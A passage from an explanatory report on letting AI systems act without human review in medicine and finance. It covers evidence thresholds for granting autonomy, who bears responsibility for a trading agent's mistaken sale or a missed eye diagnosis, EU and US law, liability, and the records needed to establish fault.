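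### Widening and narrowing permission

Agreement with physicians is the most common evidence for giving a system more freedom, but it can hide the most important failure, which is approving requests that should be refused. If 95 of every 100 renewal requests are appropriate, software that approves everything will agree with careful physicians 95% of the time and catch none of the five inappropriate ones. The American College of Physicians (2026) is right that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the software misses significant problems, contributes to medication errors or works worse for some groups of patients.

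The better measure is the share of inappropriate requests that the software refers. A pilot with 250 patients might include only 12 such requests. Even if the software referred all 12, it could plausibly miss about one in five in the long run. Evaluators can learn more by adding test cases with a known problem, such as a dangerous combination of medicines.

A system should also have to meet a standard set beforehand. Doctronic's proposal lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but gives no minimum rate. Utah was stricter with another company, Legion. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's software on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before the state moves to random sampling.

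To pass the 250-request stage, Legion can have at most four disagreements with physicians. Software that physicians disagreed with 3% of the time would still pass by luck about one time in eight. It would have almost no chance of passing the next stage, which allows nine disagreements in 1,000. The longer stage is therefore much better at catching such software, but during it patients receive medicines before anyone has reviewed the renewal. Requiring 1,000 reviews in advance would be safer but would delay the pilot by a few months.

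A system that performs well on one kind of case should gain more autonomy only for that kind. Utah has followed this principle in part. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that in October the state authorised the first AI system to issue initial prescriptions, for acne, but a doctor must review every case. The system can choose only from a list of treatments applied to the skin, according to Mesko's *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (2026). Mesko expects autonomy to grow through narrow uses like this one, and wants monitoring to continue when the underlying model changes. After a major update, the system should return to an earlier stage.

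Narrowing the system's permission to act alone should take less evidence than widening it. If one error does as much harm as 100 unnecessary referrals, then referring 50 cases unnecessarily does half as much harm as one error. A cluster of serious misses, a worse result in a random audit of cleared patients, or a sudden change in who uses the service is enough reason to refer more cases while someone investigates. This works only if there are still enough staff to handle them. A hospital that cuts its radiology staff as soon as the software clears a third of the scans will have too few people to read those scans if it has to withdraw the permission.

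## Who is responsible when no person made the decision

A hospital that lets software clear scans without human review, or a customer who turns off approvals for a bot's trades, has decided how much the system may do but not what it does in a particular case. When a case goes wrong, a regulator or a court still needs someone to hold responsible.

Reed and colleagues, legal researchers at Queen Mary University of London, trace the difficulty to the way most regulation holds people responsible for an activity because it assumes they can foresee and control its risks. The user of an autonomous system may be unable to predict what it will do or to step in before it acts. Much of the remaining knowledge and control lies with other companies, including the developer that trains the model and the integrator that builds it into a product for a particular job.

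### One trade and one diagnosis

Suppose an investment firm uses an agent to manage its clients' shares. A client who holds 10,000 shares in a company asks the firm to sell 2,000. The agent instead sells until 2,000 are left, so it sells 6,000 too many. By the time anyone notices, the price has risen by $5, so buying back the extra shares costs $30,000 more than they sold for.

The developer had updated the language model a week earlier, and the new version interprets short instructions about quantities differently. The integrator had tested its agent only with the old version. The agent's order tool has separate boxes for the number of shares to sell and the number to keep, which are easy to confuse. The firm allows orders of up to 10,000 shares, so the order for 8,000 passed the firm's checks.

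Suppose an eye clinic uses a device that screens for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician. The device's maker built it on another company's image model, and that company knows the model does poorly on hazy pictures. The maker tested the device mainly on middle-aged patients and found it accurate. Most of the clinic's patients are over 75, and many have cataracts, which make the pictures hazy. The device clears a patient who has the disease, and a year later the patient has lost part of their sight. Anyone who knew about the model's weakness, the maker's tests and the clinic's patients could have predicted the mistake, but nobody knew all three.

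Reed and colleagues explain why information about risks often fails to reach the user. Suppliers may keep it confidential or may not have noticed the risk themselves, and some risks appear only once someone combines the parts. A user can ask for disclosure in a contract, but has to know what to ask for.

A trading bot's mistake is easier to investigate than a diagnostic AI's. The client will see the wrong number of shares on the next statement, while the firm still has the records and remembers the software update. The maker of the diagnostic AI may have replaced its software twice by the time the patient's sight fails.

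### Holding the user accountable

The simplest answer is that whoever uses the system is responsible for it. AFM says that market participants remain fully accountable for what their systems do, however complex the technology, and FMSB agrees. On this view, the investment firm owes its client the $30,000 and can then try to recover it from the integrator or the developer. The client does not need to find out which of them caused the mistake.

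Glah (2026) reports in *The AI Act is coming for your trading system* that, under ESMA's February briefing, firms are responsible even for algorithms they buy from third parties and should be able to suspend or terminate the trading at any time. Glah founded a company that sells trading technology, but the account matches the existing rules. The briefing itself is not binding, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

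At least one regulator has rejected the defence that no person made the decision. According to Reed and colleagues, the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator replied that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

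The same rule works less well for the missed diagnosis. The clinic chose the device and could have asked whether the maker had tested it on older patients. But it cannot inspect or retrain the model, and a small clinic may be unable to compensate a patient for lost sight. Strict accountability can also discourage monitoring. Reed and colleagues point out that a firm that monitors its system closely creates evidence that it knew about a fault, while one that monitors little can plead ignorance. That effect matters most in diagnosis, where only an audit may reveal the misses.

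### A sponsor for every agent

AFM would also give every agent that can submit, change, route or cancel orders a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company legally answerable for it. If an agent created others, they would inherit its regulatory status, so a firm could not escape responsibility by letting its agent delegate a sale.

Naming a sponsor for each agent would help most when an order has passed through several agents and nobody can tell whose instruction started it. In the example, everyone already knows that the agent belonged to the investment firm, and naming the firm as sponsor would not show whether the update or the order tool caused the mistake. AFM suggests that responsibility should stay with those who design, deploy, operate, supervise or benefit from an agent, but does not say how they should divide a loss.

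The proposal is also harder to apply to private investors. If the customer were the sponsor, they would be legally responsible for software they cannot test. If the supplier were the sponsor, it would have a stronger reason to test the agent, but would probably want to restrict what customers could tell it to do. Medicine needs such a rule less, because every authorised device already has a named manufacturer.

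### Responsibility without approving each action

Requiring a person to approve every action would make it clear who decided, but Breeden considers this unlikely to be realistic for all agent actions and says that finance may need more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks. Firms could still require approval for some actions. If the investment firm had required it for any sale of more than half a client's holding, someone could have compared the order with the client's message and stopped it. The eye clinic doesn't have this option, because a clinician would have to read the picture to approve a result responsibly, and the device is meant to replace that work.

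In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that a person can control an agent in advance by setting its rules, values and limits and specifying when it must refer a case to a human. The person later inspects what the agent did and revises the rules. In return, they must answer for the result even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. This is a moral duty to explain and justify what happened, so it does not settle who should pay.

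Baum and colleagues' account is more useful for finding where oversight failed. They distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, each of which suggests a different place to look for responsibility. The client clearly asked to sell 2,000 shares, but the agent turned the request into the wrong order. That looks like a failure of translation, which points to the developer and the integrator. The maker of the eye device failed at specification because the device had no rule for referring patients with hazy pictures. If the clinic never audited the patients the device cleared, it also failed at inspection.

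### The gap that the Mills Review found

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) examined AI in retail financial services for the FCA. It describes how a person's role changes as AI becomes more autonomous, from operating it as a tool to observing it as it acts within agreed limits. Reed and colleagues quote the review's warning that the regulator may be unable to "identify a de facto responsible party" for the outcome of an AI-mediated decision.

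Despite this gap, Mills concludes that the existing framework is sound. It includes the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named people at financial firms personally responsible for the areas they run. No participating firm argued for changing this model, but that is weak evidence that it will work for autonomous systems, since firms have reasons to prefer rules they already know. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to such systems.

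In the trading example, the regime would let the FCA question a manager about why the firm had not retested its agent after the update. It would not help someone who lost money by following a general-purpose chatbot's advice, because such tools can fall outside financial regulation. Mills found that about 26% of UK adults trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, but few realise they would have no formal route to compensation. According to A&O Shearman, the FCA planned to review which activities it regulates within three to six months of the July report.

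### Sharing duties along the chain

Reed and colleagues would keep the user mainly responsible but give its suppliers duties based on what they know, what they control and how they contributed to the risk. In the trading example, the developer would have to announce the update, the integrator would have to retest the agent, and the firm would have to check that this had happened. In the diagnostic example, the developer would have to disclose the weakness on hazy pictures. The maker would then have to test the tool on older patients, and the clinic would have to say what kinds of patients it sees.

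Regulators already have some ways to oversee suppliers. The FCA requires firms that outsource important functions to ensure that their suppliers disclose serious problems, cooperate with the regulator and give access to relevant data. The UK Treasury can also designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. Such a supplier must assess itself every year and take part in tests and crisis exercises. A major model developer could qualify, but the regime exists to prevent widespread disruption and would do little about one client's $30,000 loss.

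This proposal fits the two examples better than the other main ones, because none of the companies could have reliably prevented the mistake without information from the others. Microsoft helped fund the research, and as a supplier of AI services it would probably take on some of these duties.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that disclosure by suppliers is enough. They argue that agents widen the gaps in what developers, integrators and users know, and that responsibility remains split among many parties. The trading example supports their objection, since even an honest developer might announce only that the new version "follows instructions better" because it had never tested the integrator's order tool.

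Sharing responsibility could also leave the victim arguing with three companies about who owes what. It would be fairer for one of them to pay first and then recover the money from the others. The investment firm is the natural choice for the trade because it accepted the client's instruction. For the diagnosis, the device maker is a better choice than the clinic because it controls the design and can insure against missed diagnoses across thousands of patients.

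Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. Reed and colleagues suggest that, when the law requires reasonable care, an AI system should do at least as well as a person would in the same situation. The trading agent fails that test, because few traders would sell 8,000 shares when asked to sell 2,000. The eye device might pass despite missing the disease, because clinicians miss some cases too. Reed and colleagues add that society might accept a diagnostic system slightly worse than the average specialist if specialists are scarce and the system greatly shortens the wait.

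### What European law requires

The EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows the text as amended in July 2026, lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
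- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely.

The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. For most high-risk systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each result. An eye clinic could probably meet much of the article by having specialists audit cases the device clears and giving them the authority to withdraw the device. The article makes oversight possible but does not ensure that it works. Reed and colleagues note that a separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign competent overseers, monitor the system, keep logs and suspend use if risks emerge.

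None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most systems and a year later for those in regulated products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, including medical devices.

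Under the EU's AI Act, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for. Most diagnostic AI is high-risk for the first reason, since EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the only exceptions are a narrow group of low-risk devices that makers may certify themselves. Manufacturers' associations asked for medical devices to follow device law alone, but EU lawmakers refused.

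Trading algorithms do not qualify as high-risk through either route, because they do not need an outside safety assessment and are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* identifies the financial uses on the list as credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. These determine whether a particular person can get a loan or afford cover. A trading algorithm makes no such decision about anyone, although a faulty one can lose many people money. Glah reports that ESMA confirmed the exclusion in February but noted that the list is subject to annual review.

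For now, trading firms have more specific duties to oversee their algorithms than makers of diagnostic devices do, because the EU trading rules on order limits and kill switches already apply. Diagnostic devices must comply with device law, but Article 14 of the AI Act will not bind their makers for almost two years. A general-purpose agent could fall outside the high-risk rules altogether. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but their classification depends largely on their intended use.

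### What American law requires

In US medicine, responsibility depends partly on whether software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, and the FDA's guidance of January 2026 explains how the agency applies the exemption. To be exempt, software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines, offer recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

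The FDA previously held that software was generally a device if it offered a single recommendation instead of several options. In its January guidance, the agency says it does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The eye-screening device cannot use the exemption, because it analyses images and no clinician reviews its result. A language model that reads a patient's notes and suggests a diagnosis to a doctor might qualify. The doctor would then be the main safeguard, and the FDA would not have examined the software's accuracy. Doctors can miss errors even in recommendations they are able to review, as the trial in Pakistan showed.

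US banking regulators publish guidance on how banks should test, validate and monitor their models, but the amended version does not cover generative or agentic AI. A bank is still responsible for the trades its agent makes, but both the bank and anyone who later has to judge whether it was careless have less guidance on how much testing is enough.

Brokers must already apply automatic controls, which can stop an agent's order that is far too large but not one that is unwise or different from what the customer meant. Lawmakers have questioned the SEC about retail trading by AI agents, and the CFTC, which regulates derivatives, held a forum in October 2026. Neither step creates a new duty for brokers or the companies that supply the agents.

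On 10 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. The board cannot make binding law, so these practices would affect who is responsible only if national regulators adopted them.

### Who bears the loss

When a private investor's own agent makes a bad trade, the trade normally stands and the investor usually bears the loss. Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law on automated contracts, which countries can choose whether to adopt. It makes the user responsible unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. That exception is hard to apply on a stock exchange, where a buyer does not know who is selling, let alone what the seller told an agent to do.

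The investor could try to recover the money from the broker or the agent's supplier. The claim would be strongest if the broker had broken a promise, for example by accepting an order above the investor's spending limit. It would be much weaker if the agent had stayed within its limits but misinterpreted its instructions. Robinhood says it does not control or supervise outside agents, a statement meant to leave such losses with the customer. That argument is less convincing for the ready-made agents Robinhood now offers, because the company selected them and presented them to its customers.

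Agents that make payments raise the same problem. Breeden lists liability for mistaken or fraudulent transactions among the biggest open questions, and the UK Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should change.

A patient harmed by a wrong autonomous diagnosis may have a claim against the clinic, the device maker or both. In the United States, the patient would generally have to show that the clinic was careless or that the device was defective, and the details vary by state. Digital Diagnostics makes this easier by voluntarily accepting liability for the performance of its eye-screening device.

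A new EU product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defective product even if it was not careless. The maker of a defective component, such as the image model inside the eye device, can be liable too. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses, so it would help the patient but not the investor.

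The patient would still have to show that the device was defective, and one missed diagnosis does not prove this. A device with a sensitivity of 87% misses 13 of every 100 people with the disease even when it works as its maker promised. Those 13 may get no compensation unless the maker has agreed to pay for every miss.

### The records needed to establish fault

Suppose an update cuts a diagnostic device's sensitivity from 87% to 80%, so that it misses 20 of every 100 people with the disease instead of 13. If the new version misses everyone the old one missed, the update harmed seven of those 20 patients. Each of the 20 can show only a 35% chance of being one of the seven. Civil courts usually require claimants to show that the update more likely than not harmed them, so all 20 could lose even though it harmed seven of them.

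Good records can help identify the patients whom the update harmed. If the clinic has kept the pictures and the maker has kept the old version, an expert can run all 20 pictures through that version, and it will flag the seven harmed patients. This comparison does not help if the device stayed the same while the clinic's patients grew older. The important records would then be those of what the maker had said about older patients and what the clinic had said about its own patients.

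The investment firm can run a similar test by giving the client's request to both versions of the agent many times. If the old version sells 2,000 shares in all 50 runs and the new one sells 8,000 in 30 of its 50, the update is clearly part of the cause. The firm needs the developer's help for this because it cannot rerun a model the developer has withdrawn.

| Record | What it shows about the trade | What it shows about the diagnosis |
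|---|---|---|
| Instructions and permissions | What the client asked for and what the agent was allowed to do | Which patients and cameras the maker had approved |
| Versions and settings | Which model, order tool and memory the agent used | Which software and threshold produced the result |
| Inputs | The messages and prices the agent received | The original picture and its quality score |
| Tests and notices from suppliers | Whether anyone announced the update or retested the agent | Whether the maker knew about and disclosed the weakness |
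| Warnings and human actions | Who saw an alert or approved the order | Whether anyone audited the result or overrode it |

The AFM wants firms that use self-learning algorithms to record model versions, retraining, changes to the objective and human interventions. An agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for these records. Reed and colleagues quote the Mills Review's broader test, which is whether people can find out "what an agent did, on what authority, and with what result".

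Someone also has to make companies keep records that could be used against them. The EU's product liability directive does this by letting a court order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court can presume that its product was defective. This weakens companies' incentive to stay ignorant, which Reed and colleagues describe, but a company can hand over only the records it has made.

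The time limits for keeping records fit the two examples badly. EU investment firms must keep data on their orders for five years, although a client would probably notice the wrong sale within weeks. The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. But the eye patient lost no sight until a year after the scan. Clinics usually keep the scan for much longer than the logs, but it does not show which version of the software analysed it or what threshold the device used.
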